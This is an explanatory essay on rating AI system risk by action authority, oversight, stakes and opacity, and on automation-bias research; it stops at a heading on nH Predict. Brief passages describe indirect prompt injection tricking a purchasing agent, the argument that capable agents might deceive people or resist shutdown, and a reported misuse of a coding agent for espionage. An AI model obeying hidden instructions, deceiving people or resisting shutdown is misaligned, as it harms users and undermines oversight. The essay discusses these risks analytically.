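# Why an AI system that only recommends in a low-stakes domain is rated low risk, and one that acts alone and unexplained on people's lives is rated high risk

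## Two AI systems and how an error becomes harm

Before a company or public agency uses an artificial intelligence (AI) system, someone usually has to judge how much harm it could do. This is called AI risk assessment. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) divides it into two stages: identifying what could go wrong, then estimating how likely and how severe each harm would be. Assessors often follow a rule of thumb that a system deserves a higher rating if it acts instead of advising, if nobody outside it can stop it, if its mistakes harm people, and if nobody can see why it decided as it did. By that rule, a program that suggests songs belongs near the bottom of the scale, and one that cuts off disability payments on its own belongs near the top.

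Few people would dispute either rating, but the reasons for them are less obvious than they seem, partly because the song program may well be wrong far more often than the high-risk system.

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, which may be "recommendations, or decisions", so the definition covers both systems that advise and systems that act. It also defines risk as the combination of the probability that harm occurs and the severity of that harm. A rare error can therefore carry more risk than a frequent one if the harm it causes is severe enough.

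### The two systems

Both systems are fictional. The *playlist recommender* suggests songs to listeners of a small music service based on what they have played before. Nothing plays until a listener presses a button, and listeners can ignore suggestions that don't appeal to them.

The *benefit-suspension system* belongs to a public agency that pays disability benefits. It processes the agency's records, classifies some recipients as no longer eligible, and stops their payments without a caseworker checking first. Those recipients get a notice that their payments have stopped, but the notice does not explain why.

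They differ in four respects, and each respect needs a definition.

**Action authority** is what a system may do without a person carrying out or approving the step. The playlist recommender has almost none because it is a *recommendation-only system*, one whose output has no effect until a person acts on it. The benefit-suspension system has complete authority over a single step, but that step is the one that matters to the recipient.

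**Outside oversight** is the ability of people outside the system to stop, correct or reverse what it does. A complaints office that can restore a payment before the rent is due provides much more oversight than one that answers nine months later, regardless of their formal powers.

**Stakes** are how bad an uncorrected error is for the people it affects, which depends on how severe the harm is, how reversible it is, and how many people it affects. A dull song wastes half a minute of the listener's time, while a missing disability payment can cause the recipient to lose their home.

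**Opacity** is the degree to which the people who use a system, check it or live with its outputs cannot find out why it gave an output. The playlist recommender may be as opaque as the benefit-suspension system, since few listeners could explain why a given song turned up, but they don't need to. A disability claimant who wants to contest a suspension needs to know the reason for it. The European Commission's *AI Act* page says that when nobody can find out why a system made a decision, such as one on a public benefit application, it becomes hard to tell whether the applicant was treated unfairly.

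One taxonomy that Irigoyen and colleagues review also lists the degree of automation and the degree of transparency among the sources of AI risk. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) treats risk as arising from the deployment of a system for a particular decision, not as a trait of the system itself. It considers how much weight the output carries beside other evidence and what follows if the decision is wrong. On this view, the same software could be harmless when ranking songs and dangerous when ranking patients on a waiting list for surgery.

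### "High risk" and the legal category "high-risk"

In ordinary speech, "high risk" is a judgement of degree. The AI Act also has a category spelled with a hyphen, *high-risk*, and a system is either in it or out of it. Systems that are high risk in the ordinary sense usually fall into this category, but not always.

For systems that are not part of a regulated product, the legal category depends on the *intended purpose*, the use for which the provider presents the system. The Act's Annex III lists the high-risk uses. One entry covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) include invalidity benefits among their examples for this entry. The benefit-suspension system would clearly be high-risk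 if a European authority ran it.

The system would remain high-risk even if the agency took away its power to act. Under the draft, human involvement cannot change a system's purpose, and a provider cannot escape the category simply by requiring a person to take part. In one of the draft's examples, a system works out whether someone qualifies for unemployment benefit and only makes a recommendation to a case handler, but the Commission still classes it as high-risk. A narrow exemption covers minor tasks, such as a chatbot that gives a case handler an applicant's age but plays no part in the evaluation. The legal category therefore depends much more on the domain than on the system's authority to act, and the label "high-risk" does not measure all four factors.

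High-risk systems are allowed, but they come with duties, including human oversight. According to the European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025), the rules for Annex III systems apply from 2 December 2027. Duball's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reports that the guidelines were still a draft when the Commission opened a consultation on 19 May 2026.

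The playlist recommender is low risk on any reading. Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, lists personalised product suggestions on its *Risk levels* page among the applications that present no particular risk. The same page also places recommendation algorithms in a "limited risk" tier with transparency duties, which is slightly inconsistent, but neither tier is close to high-risk. Music software inside a physical product also seems to avoid the high-risk category. According to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, a music recommender in a connected toy would not count as a safety component of the toy.

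### A formula for the path from error to harm

A wrong output does no harm by existing. Someone or something has to act on it, nobody must catch it in time, and the person at the far end must lose something. Multiplying these steps together gives the expected harm in a year:

H = N × p × a × (1 − c) × s

- N is the number of outputs a year.
- p is the share of outputs that are wrong.
- a is the share of wrong outputs that a person or the system itself acts on.
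- c is the share of those actions that someone stops or reverses in time.
- s is the average loss from each of the rest.

Each share applies only to what the previous step has let through, so no safeguard is counted twice. A listener who ignores a bad suggestion lowers a. A caseworker who restores a payment before the recipient has lost anything raises c. Back pay that arrives after an eviction changes neither a nor c, and at best makes s somewhat smaller.

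| | Playlist recommender | Benefit-suspension system |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs a year (N) | 1,000,000 suggestions | 100,000 suspensions |
| Share wrong (p) | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Share of wrong outputs acted on (a) | 0.3 | 1 |
| Share stopped or reversed in time (c) | 0 | 0 |
| Average loss from the rest (s) | $0.01 | $2,000 |
| Yearly harm (H) | $600 | $4,000,000 |

Of a million songs the playlist recommender suggests, 200,000 are ones the listener will not like. Listeners play 30% of those, or 60,000 songs. They cannot get back the half-minute wasted on each, so c is zero. At one cent of damage per song, the total is 1,000,000 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 1 × $0.01 = $600.

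The benefit-suspension system makes 100,000 suspensions and gets 2% of them wrong, so 2,000 people lose money they were entitled to. Every suspension takes effect because no one has to approve it, and nobody reverses the wrong ones before the loss occurs. At $2,000 per person, the total loss is 100,000 × 0.02 × 1 × 1 × $2,000 = $4,000,000.

The playlist recommender's error rate is ten times that of the other system, and it produces ten times as many outputs, so it makes a hundred times as many mistakes in a year. An assessor who compared the two on accuracy alone would wrongly rate the recommender as the riskier system.

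The second total is about 6,700 times the first. Nearly all of the gap comes from the stakes, since s differs by a factor of 200,000. That far outweighs the other differences, including the two that favour the benefit-suspension system. The power to act seems to matter much less here, since a differs by a factor of only a little over three. This is partly an artefact of the example, which sets c to zero for both systems and so leaves out the effect of oversight. Still, the comparison is a good reason not to give the four factors equal weight.

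The letters do not match the factors one to one, either. Action authority mainly affects a, which is 1 by definition for a system that acts alone. For a system that only advises, a depends on the person receiving the advice, and it can be close to 1 when people follow a machine against other evidence (automation bias). Outside oversight is c. Stakes are split across the terms, with severity in s, the number of people in the product of the earlier terms, and reversibility affecting both c and s. Opacity has no letter of its own but acts through the others.

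Kandikatla and Radeljić break the consequence of a wrong decision into severity, probability and the chance of detecting the error before it does damage. These correspond roughly to *s*, *p* and *c*, and the weight of the system's output in the decision is related to *a*. They sort these factors into levels instead of multiplying them. Sorting is the more common practice because assessors seldom have figures as exact as the ones above.

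### Where the arithmetic needs care

Every number in the table is fictional and was kept round to make the arithmetic easy. The formula shows which quantities matter and how they combine, but the four million dollars of harm in the example is not an estimate for any real benefit system.

The average s also doesn't show how the losses are distributed. Suppose that of the 2,000 people wrongly cut off, 1,980 lose $1,000 each and the other 20 lose $101,000 each because they lose their homes. The total is still $4,000,000 and the average $2,000. Most people would think this system worse than one that costs all 2,000 people $2,000 each, but H is the same for both.

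A case from Michigan suggests that the long tail is real. From 2013 the state's unemployment insurance agency used an automated system, MiDAS, to find fraudulent claims. Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, puts the number of people wrongly accused at about 40,000. Claimants first lost their benefits. Later losses included garnished wages, repossessed cars, foreclosure and bankruptcy, and some claimants were still failing credit checks years afterwards. A class action of roughly 3,000 people ended in a $20 million settlement, about $6,700 each, on top of benefits that the state had already repaid. People who join a lawsuit may have lost more than most, so this figure is not an estimate of s for the whole group, but it does suggest that $2,000 is not an unreasonably high guess.

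Dollars are a poor unit for some of this harm. The same loss hurts more when a person has nothing in reserve, and recipients of income support usually don't. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), an Australian investigation into cancelled unemployment payments, notes that the payment already leaves its recipients below the poverty line and that losing it can be catastrophic. The law raises the same difficulty. *Operationalizing ‘Risk’ as a Legal and Computational Concept*, a research project at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, starts from the observation that "risk" in the AI Act implies a quantity, while the fundamental rights the Act is meant to protect call for a qualitative judgement. Losing an income without a reason wrongs a person even if the money comes back the next day, but s would be close to zero.

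The Australian case also exposes an ambiguity in p, because "wrong" needs a standard. A law of April 2022 gave officials discretion over whether to cancel a payment after repeated failures to meet job-search duties. The software did not change. As ACS, Australia's professional body for computing, recounts, an officer recorded the failure and the cancellation followed at once, with no one weighing whether it should. The news agency AAP gives the toll as 964 people between April 2022 and July 2024. Measured against the law, all 964 cancellations were wrong. Measured against what a careful official would have decided, perhaps only some were, and nobody can now say how many. An assessor has to pick the standard before p means anything. (The Ombudsman describes computer-based automated decision-making and does not call it AI, but the path from error to harm is the same.)

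Finally, the terms affect one another, so an assessor can't always change one without changing the others. Opacity is the clearest example. It lowers c, because a person who doesn't know why a payment stopped has little to put in an appeal, and a reviewer who can't see the reasoning has little to check. It also makes p uncertain. If the agency knows only that p is between 0.02 and 0.2, then H for the benefit-suspension system could be anywhere from $4 million to $40 million.

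The uncertainty was larger in Michigan. According to Undark's *Government’s Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges*, the agency later acknowledged that most cases from 2013 to 2015 ran from start to finish without human review. Claimants could object, but MiDAS sent its questionnaire to an online mailbox that many had no reason to open, and allowed ten days for a reply. After a fraud notice and a 30-day appeal period, it began taking wages and tax refunds. So c was probably not far above zero in practice. As for p, Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that the system had flagged 53,633 cases as fraud, and that the state's check of some of them found 93% to be wrong. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) gives the counts behind that percentage: the state had re-examined 22,427 cases and found no fraud in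 20,965.

The 93% is a share of the fraud findings the state reviewed, not of every claim that MiDAS processed, though accounts of the case often shorten it to an "error rate" of 93%. It can still be compared with the fictional 2%, which is also a share of adverse decisions. With a p of 0.93, the benefit-suspension system would do $186 million of harm a year instead of $4 million. Carr relates that the pattern came to light when claimants contested their cases and lawyers found that neither the agency nor the state could produce evidence for the accusations. Successful appeals are one of the main ways an agency learns that its decisions are wrong, so a system that gives no reasons tends to suppress the complaints that would reveal its error rate.

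## Action authority: advising, acting with approval and acting alone

Suppose the music service now lets the playlist recommender buy concert tickets. The system picks a concert, charges the listener's card and sends the ticket without anyone confirming the purchase. In a year it buys 10,000 tickets. It predicts taste no more accurately than before, so 20% of the tickets are for concerts the listener doesn't want to attend, and each of those wastes $50. The yearly harm is 10,000 × 0.2 × 1 × 1 × $50 = $100,000.

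| | Song suggestions | Ticket purchases | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs a year (N) | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 100 times smaller |
| Share wrong (p) | 0.2 | 0.2 | none |
| Share of wrong outputs acted on (a) | 0.3 | 1 | 3.3 times larger |
| Share stopped or reversed in time (c) | 0 | 0 | none |
| Average loss from the rest (s) | $0.01 | $50 | 5,000 times larger |
| Yearly harm (H) | $600 | $100,000 | 167 times larger |

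Most of the difference comes from s, as in the comparison with the benefit-suspension system. The listener also loses the chance to refuse, which raises a, but this seems to matter little.

That impression is misleading. If the system only recommended the same tickets, and listeners bought 30% of the bad suggestions, as they do with songs, the harm would be $30,000. But people who will try any song for half a minute tend to check the date and the price before they spend $50. If they bought only 2% of the bad suggestions, the harm would be $2,000, and letting the system buy on its own would multiply it by fifty. The chance to refuse matters more when more is at stake, but only if people check before they accept, and they often don't.

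### How authority adds risk

A person who can refuse brings in information that the system lacks. The listener may have moved to another city or may already have a ticket, and listening history doesn't show either. The check requires no work from the service because each listener makes it for their own case. When the system buys without asking, these facts emerge only after the money is spent.

Authority to act also shortens the time for correction, because a bad action starts doing damage at once, while a bad recommendation does none until someone acts on it. Suppose a fault makes the system pick 100 unwanted tickets an hour overnight, and staff notice after ten hours. They find 1,000 strange suggestions if the system only recommends, but $50,000 of charges if it buys the tickets. In the formula, c falls because people have less time to step in, and N can rise because the system no longer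 has to wait for approval.

Each new tool gives a program more ways to do damage, and some of them come from combining tools. A program that reads web pages can pick up false information, and one with a payment card can overspend. A program with both can obey an instruction to buy something that a stranger has hidden in a web page. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) counts it among the main dangers of *AI agents*, systems that pursue a goal through a series of actions with software tools or devices.

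Their framework scores action authority on three levels: low for a system that only reads or advises, medium for one that creates or changes content, and high for one that can carry out full transactions. It scores eleven other dimensions in the same way, and a single high score puts the whole system in the top risk tier. The ticket buyer would be in that tier whether a ticket cost $50 or 50 cents. Liu and colleagues chose this rule so that averaging could not hide one serious danger. As a result, a system that can waste pocket money gets the same rating as one that can empty a pension fund, even though the framework also scores reversibility and the number of people affected.

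### The five control categories of a military standard

Engineers of weapons and aircraft had to rate the authority of software long before AI agents existed. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (MIL-STD-882E, 2012) sorts software by how much control it has over hardware that could hurt someone.

Safety engineers can use past failures to estimate how likely a valve or a bearing is to fail. Most software is written for one application and has no such history. The standard therefore uses the severity of the possible accident and the software's degree of control. An agency that doesn't know its system's error rate has the same problem, but it could at least establish which actions the system can take without anyone's approval.

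| Category | What the software does | What stands between a fault and an accident |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls potentially dangerous hardware by itself | No planned way for anyone or anything else to detect the fault and step in safely |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls the hardware by itself, or displays information on which an operator must act immediately | Time for an independent safeguard or an operator to step in |
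| 3. Redundant fault-tolerant | Issues commands that someone or something else must complete, or supplies information for critical decisions | Several independent safeguards for each hazard |
| 4. Influential | Gives operators safety-related information for their decisions | The operator need not act on it to avoid an accident |
| 5. No safety impact | Neither controls nor informs anything that matters to safety | No route from the fault to an accident |

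(Here 1 means the most authority. The other scales in this section run the opposite way.)

The same code moves from category 1 to category 2 when engineers add an independent cut-off and enough time to use it. Category 3 requires more than one safeguard. *Assessing the Software Control Autonomy of System Functions in Safety-Critical Systems* (Tran, Tran and Tran, 2022) describes one version in which the software cannot start an action until an independent outside party agrees. From category 4 down, a fault may lose useful information but does not cause an accident.

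Tran and colleagues define "independent" controllers strictly. The controllers must take their data from different sources, decide separately, act separately, be built separately and fail in different ways. A caseworker who approves suspensions after reading only a summary written by the benefit-suspension system would not meet the first condition. If the records behind the summary are wrong, both the system and the caseworker will be wrong.

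The standard's second category, one step below full autonomy, includes some software with no authority to act. A collision alarm belongs there if the operator must respond to it immediately and a missed alarm allows a crash. The categories reflect how much safety depends on the software, which is not quite the same as what the software is allowed to do. When a person has the formal power to decide but no time and no other information, safety depends heavily on software that cannot act itself.

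In *MIL-STD-882E*, a set of conference slides, Smith (2012) explains that engineers start with a known hazard, determine how much control the software has over it, and then combine that with severity to set the amount of analysis and testing. A category therefore applies to a single function rather than a whole product, so the playlist system's song suggestions and ticket purchases would get separate ratings even though both run in one app. As a precaution, Tran and colleagues treat a function as fully autonomous until the analysis supports a lower rating, and they give software shared by several functions the rating of the most autonomous one.

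The standard covers defence systems, so neither fictional system falls under it. By analogy, the original playlist recommender belongs in category 5 and the benefit-suspension system in category 1. If the agency held every suspension for two weeks and an independent office had the staff to check them and cancel the wrong ones, the benefit-suspension system would move to category 2 without a change to its code.

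These definitions come from the 2012 text. GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) lists Change 1, an amended version dated 27 September 2023, as current. AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* says the safety process must also cover hazards from AI and autonomous weapons.

### Ten levels, four stages and what happens when automation fails

Research on human factors, the study of how people work with machines, produced a finer scale. Sheridan and Verplank devised it in 1978 for remote-controlled work under the sea, and Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens revised it in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000). Its ten levels run as follows:

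1. The person does everything without help.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows them to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out the suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to object, then acts.
7. It acts, and always informs the person afterwards.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if asked.
9. It acts, and its own program determines whether the person hears of it.
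10. It acts and ignores the person.

The largest step is probably the one from level 5 to level 6, because it changes what happens when the person doesn't respond. If a listener is asleep when the message arrives, a level 5 system buys nothing, while a level 6 system buys a ticket. For anyone who doesn't read the message, a is 0 at level 5 and 1 at level 6, even though a company could describe both designs as keeping the customer in control.

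Parasuraman and colleagues also divided a task into four stages that can be automated separately: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and implementing the action. The benefit-suspension system does all four. It collects the records, classifies someone as no longer eligible, selects suspension and stops the payment. An agency could automate the first two stages almost completely and leave the third to a caseworker. A single number for the whole system would not show that the caseworker makes the most important decision.

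They advised designers to look first at how automation affects the people working with it, including their workload, their grasp of the situation and their skills, and then at how reliable the automation is and how much harm a wrong outcome would do. If a system is reliable, its gathering and analysis of information can be highly automated. Where a wrong decision would do serious harm, they recommended leaving more of the choice to a person, except in emergencies when nobody could respond in time.

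Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) tested part of this advice in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*. They gathered 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation, with a later stage or a higher level counting as a higher degree. Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so they ranked the conditions within each experiment and calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree on a scale from −1 to 1.

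More automation was associated with better performance while the automation worked, with an average correlation (tau) of 0.51 across 16 experiments. Nine experiments also measured performance when the automation failed completely and people had to do the task by hand. The average correlation was then −0.34, so people who had received more help tended to perform worse without it.

The pattern was stronger in six experiments that compared automation that analyses information with automation that also selects an action. Tau was 0.68 for performance in normal operation and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. Onnasch and colleagues concluded that people should stay involved in selecting and carrying out actions wherever a breakdown would be serious. They suggested that people who make the choice themselves keep the understanding they need to take over.

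The −0.90 is striking but rests on limited evidence. The paper's table shows that only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown. The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments, and rankings cannot show how large the losses were. A breakdown also forces people to take over, whereas the benefit-suspension system would keep stopping payments, including ones it should not stop. The result is therefore more relevant to c, the ability to recover, than to the damage done before anyone notices.

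Jamieson and Skraaning go further in a reply to a researcher who had defended work on levels of automation. They doubt that experimental data can predict performance in any reasonably complex system, because the behaviour of such systems emerges from many interacting parts. Their objection is a strong reason not to use levels as forecasts, for example by assuming that level 5 will be a certain amount safer than level 6 in a real benefits office. It is a weaker reason to dismiss the simpler warning that staff who have stopped making a decision may no longer be good at it. An agency that plans to fall back on caseworkers should check whether they can still do the work.

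### Five roles for the user of an AI agent

The older scales mostly describe a machine that helps with one task. An AI agent may take dozens of steps towards a goal and involve its user in only some of them. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), Feng, McDonald and Zhang therefore classify agents by the role left to the user. The ticket buyer could take any of the five forms:

| Level and user's role | Division of work | The ticket buyer |
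|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user directs every action | The listener names a concert and tells the agent to buy a seat |
| 2. Collaborator | User and agent plan and act together | Both search for concerts, and either can take over the booking |
| 3. Consultant | The agent leads and asks for the user's knowledge and preferences | The agent plans the purchase and asks which evenings are free |
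| 4. Approver | The agent involves the user only in specified risky situations | The agent buys seats under $40 alone and asks about dearer ones |
| 5. Observer | The agent acts alone and the user can only monitor it | The listener reads a list of what the agent has bought |

The approver at level 4 reviews only the actions that someone has marked in advance as risky, so the level's name can mislead. If the developer sets the threshold at $40, a faulty system can buy fifty tickets at $39 each without asking for approval. The safety of the design depends on the list of risky actions, and the people who wrote it may not have thought of the failure that occurs.

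Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice separate from capability. A developer can use a very capable model to build an agent that asks before every step. Liu and colleagues adopt the five levels and rate levels 1 and 2 as low risk, 3 and 4 as medium and 5 as high. They score authority over transactions separately, which makes sense because an observer has much less to fear from an agent that sorts photographs than from one that spends money.

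### Should advanced AI only advise?

Some researchers want to decide in advance how much authority very capable systems should have. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) that the danger comes from a system having both great ability and its own goals. Such a system might deceive people or resist being switched off, because either could help it reach a goal its developers never intended.

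Their alternative is a "Scientist AI", which would explain the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories to explain observed data, and another would use them to answer questions. Both would express uncertainty, so the system would not present one theory as settled when several fitted the data. Its developers would train it to explain what it observes, not to please or imitate people. Researchers could use it to speed up their work. It could also serve as a guardrail for an ordinary agent by estimating the probability that a proposed action would cause harm, so that the agent could not go ahead if the probability were too high.

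Calling the guardrail "advisory" would stretch the word, because if its estimate blocks an action without a person stepping in, the system has authority, though only to prevent actions. That is usually safer than authority to act, but blocking an urgent payment can also hurt someone. A broader problem is that anyone can connect a question-answering system to a program that carries out its answers. If someone repeatedly asks the system which ticket a particular listener would most like and sends each reply to a purchasing program, the two together form an agent. The proposal therefore needs control over what people attach to the system as well as a safe design for the system itself.

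Margaret Mitchell and colleagues argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) that the risk to people grows as users hand over more control. The most autonomous agent on their scale can write and run new code. Nobody can list in advance what it might do, because it can make tools that its developers never gave it. They do not object in the same way to less autonomous agents, provided that people keep meaningful control.

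One of their examples is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles on their way. People checked the warning against other systems and found it was false. The case supports human control, but it also shows how much that control depended on a second source of information. An officer who could see only the faulty display would have had little reason to reject the warning, even with the authority to do so.

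The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that advisory systems would lose out to agents. One reason he gave was that waiting for a person's approval slows a system down, so businesses that require it will fall behind those that don't. The other was that the ability to act makes a system a better adviser, because it can choose which data to collect, run experiments, look things up and decide how long to work on a problem.

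The history of coding assistants fits the prediction. Liu and colleagues recount that these tools began by suggesting how to complete a line of code, and that later versions move through a whole project, edit its files and run the tests. An assistant that can run tests can check whether its suggestions work, which is the advantage Gwern described. But whoever directs the agent gets that advantage, including attackers. The same framework cites a November 2025 disclosure by the AI company Anthropic that a Chinese state-sponsored group had manipulated its coding agent, Claude Code, into spying on about 30 targets. The agent carried out 80 to 90% of the attack by itself.

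Gwern's argument is mainly a forecast of what people will build, and it could be correct even if Bengio and Mitchell are right about what people should build. But it exposes a gap in the harm formula, which leaves out gains. Suppose each of the 8,000 good ticket purchases is worth $15 to the listener, in time saved or in a seat that would otherwise have sold out. The benefit is then $120,000, which exceeds the $100,000 of harm. At $10 a purchase, the benefit is only $80,000, and the listeners would be better off buying their own tickets. The break-even point is $12.50 a purchase.

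That comparison is fair to the listeners as a group, because they receive the good tickets and pay for the bad ones, and any of them can turn the feature off. With the benefit-suspension system, by contrast, the agency saves the cost of caseworkers, while claimants bear the errors and cannot choose another agency. Competition and cost may well push the agency towards full automation, as Gwern's reasoning would predict, without claimants having a say in whether the savings were worth the errors.

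## When a recommendation settles the outcome

Suppose the agency decides against full automation, so the benefit-suspension system only recommends suspensions and a payment stops only when a caseworker signs. Formally, the system now has no more action authority than the playlist recommender. But the caseworkers have hundreds of files to review, and they follow 95% of its wrong recommendations. The yearly harm is then 100,000 × 0.02 × 0.95 × 1 × $2,000 = $3.8 million, compared with $4.0 million when the system acted alone. If caseworkers followed only 30% of the wrong recommendations, as listeners do with songs, the harm would be $1.2 million.

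The signature protects claimants only if caseworkers refuse to sign when the system is wrong. The overall rate of disagreement doesn't show whether they do. Suppose caseworkers reject 5,000 of the 100,000 recommendations. Those 5,000 could include all 2,000 wrong ones, in which case a is 0 and nobody loses a payment wrongly. They could also all be correct recommendations, in which case a is 1 and the review has achieved nothing. A better test is for the agency to add cases whose answer it already knows, attach a wrong recommendation to each, and count how many caseworkers sign. Several of the experiments on automation bias work roughly this way.

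### Experiments on automation bias

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* traces the idea of automation bias to aviation research and describes a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest experimental estimate of it. In that study, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a category from BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Beside each image they saw a suggested category, which they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated the AI. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

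| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Ordinary work would often produce a run of ten correct suggestions like the one that opened the study. If a system's error rate is 2%, there is about an 82% chance that the first ten recommendations a new caseworker sees are all correct. The 30% error rate that followed is less realistic. People who meet errors that often might become suspicious, so rarer errors could be even harder to catch, though the study can't show whether they are.

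Experience may protect people better than these numbers show. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers judged 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable without AI, but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers gave that rating in 19 of 30 readings either way. Thirty readings per group are too few to conclude that experts are immune, and the experienced radiologists in the mammogram study were not.

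Many of the other experiments tested people who had little reason to care. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited workers on Amazon's crowd-work platform for tasks they had no stake in and no knowledge of, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Such workers try to finish many tasks quickly. The evidence for automation bias was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own jobs, as they did in all four studies that found none.

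This is a good reason not to apply the worst laboratory figures to a conscientious specialist. It is less reassuring about a benefits office, where caseworkers know the job but those with a daily quota also have a reason to finish quickly.

Some errors are hard for even a careful expert to catch because they show only across many cases. In an experiment that the EU's Joint Research Centre published in 2025, about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. Those who received recommendations from a discriminatory system were as likely to follow them as those who received recommendations from a system designed to be fair. This is not very surprising, since a single loan refusal rarely looks discriminatory. If an agency relied on caseworkers to notice that the benefit-suspension system treated one group of claimants more harshly, it would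 probably need to show them statistics across many cases as well as individual files.

### Professionals with advice from a language model

The studies of 2025 and 2026 mostly concern large language models, which write their advice in fluent prose and can give reasons for it. In the randomised trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Half could consult unaltered recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and the other half could consult recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

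The group with unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and the other group scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Participants didn't have to look at the recommendations, but about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician.

The 14 points are an average over all six cases, three of which were the same for both groups. If the groups did equally well on those three, the loss on the cases with errors was about 28 points. Models newer than ChatGPT-4o may make fewer mistakes, which would lower p, the share of outputs that are wrong. This would not necessarily lower a, the share of wrong outputs that people act on, and a could rise if people trusted the better model more.

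Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, looked more closely at when people defer to a recommendation. They built CORA, an assistant that searches medical literature and answers with citations. Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 questions without help. They then saw CORA's answers and sources, judged whether the sources supported the answers, and could change their own answers.

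Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and corrections outnumbered harmful changes by nearly five to one. However, there were 48 cases in which the physician had been right and CORA was wrong, and in 17 of them the physician gave up the right answer. The citations seemed to make most of the difference:

| Physician right at first, CORA wrong | Cases | Gave up the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Physician thought a citation supported CORA | 23 | 15 (65%) |
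| Physician thought no citation supported CORA | 25 | 2 (8%) |

These numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign the citations at random. Questions on which a source seemed to back the wrong answer may have been harder. Still, the result weakens the case for showing sources so that people will check answers. The physicians did check, but they were more likely to accept a wrong answer when a source appeared to support it.

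This effect can look small when it is measured against all decisions. The 17 surrendered answers are 35% of the cases in which the physician was initially right and the advice was wrong, but only 2% of all 736 decisions. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) also uses all assessments as the denominator for its main figure. Medical experts estimated whether the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample was above or below 25%, then saw advice from an AI system. They changed a correct judgement to a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. Because the 560 include every assessment in which the advice was right, 7% is not an estimate of *a*, which could be several times higher. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, although it appeared to make the resulting errors larger.

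Physicians with CORA did better than physicians alone, but probably worse than CORA alone. On the 192 questions for which three physicians rated the citations, CORA's accuracy works out to about 87%, though the comparison is rough because the physicians' 82.6% covers more questions. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found the same pattern in a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, most of them older than today's language models. On average, people working with AI outperformed people alone but did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. The losses came mainly from tasks that required a decision, and combinations tended to do well when the person alone was better than the AI.

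*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes an early trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning over conventional resources, although the model performed well on its own. People have to know when to take advice to gain from it, and that may be as hard as answering the question themselves.

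The people who gain most from good advice may also be the most easily misled by bad advice. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that a model's suggestions helped less experienced physicians but not specialists, and that biased suggestions removed much of the gain. Inexperienced readers were also the easiest to mislead in the mammogram and aneurysm studies. If an agency introduced a recommender to replace senior caseworkers with cheaper new ones, it would be leaving the review of recommendations to the people least able to do it.

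Nearly all these experiments used written or simulated cases, where a mistake hurts nobody. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in actual clinics, gives a more reassuring result. It compared notes by physicians who had a chatbot's help with notes by physicians who did not. A classifier could hardly distinguish the two sets, and diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. The physicians were evidently not copying the chatbot wholesale. But the comparison covered ordinary consultations and did not isolate the chatbot's errors, so the physicians could have included some who resisted most of its advice and others who accepted only its mistakes.

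### When an employer expects agreement: nH Predict

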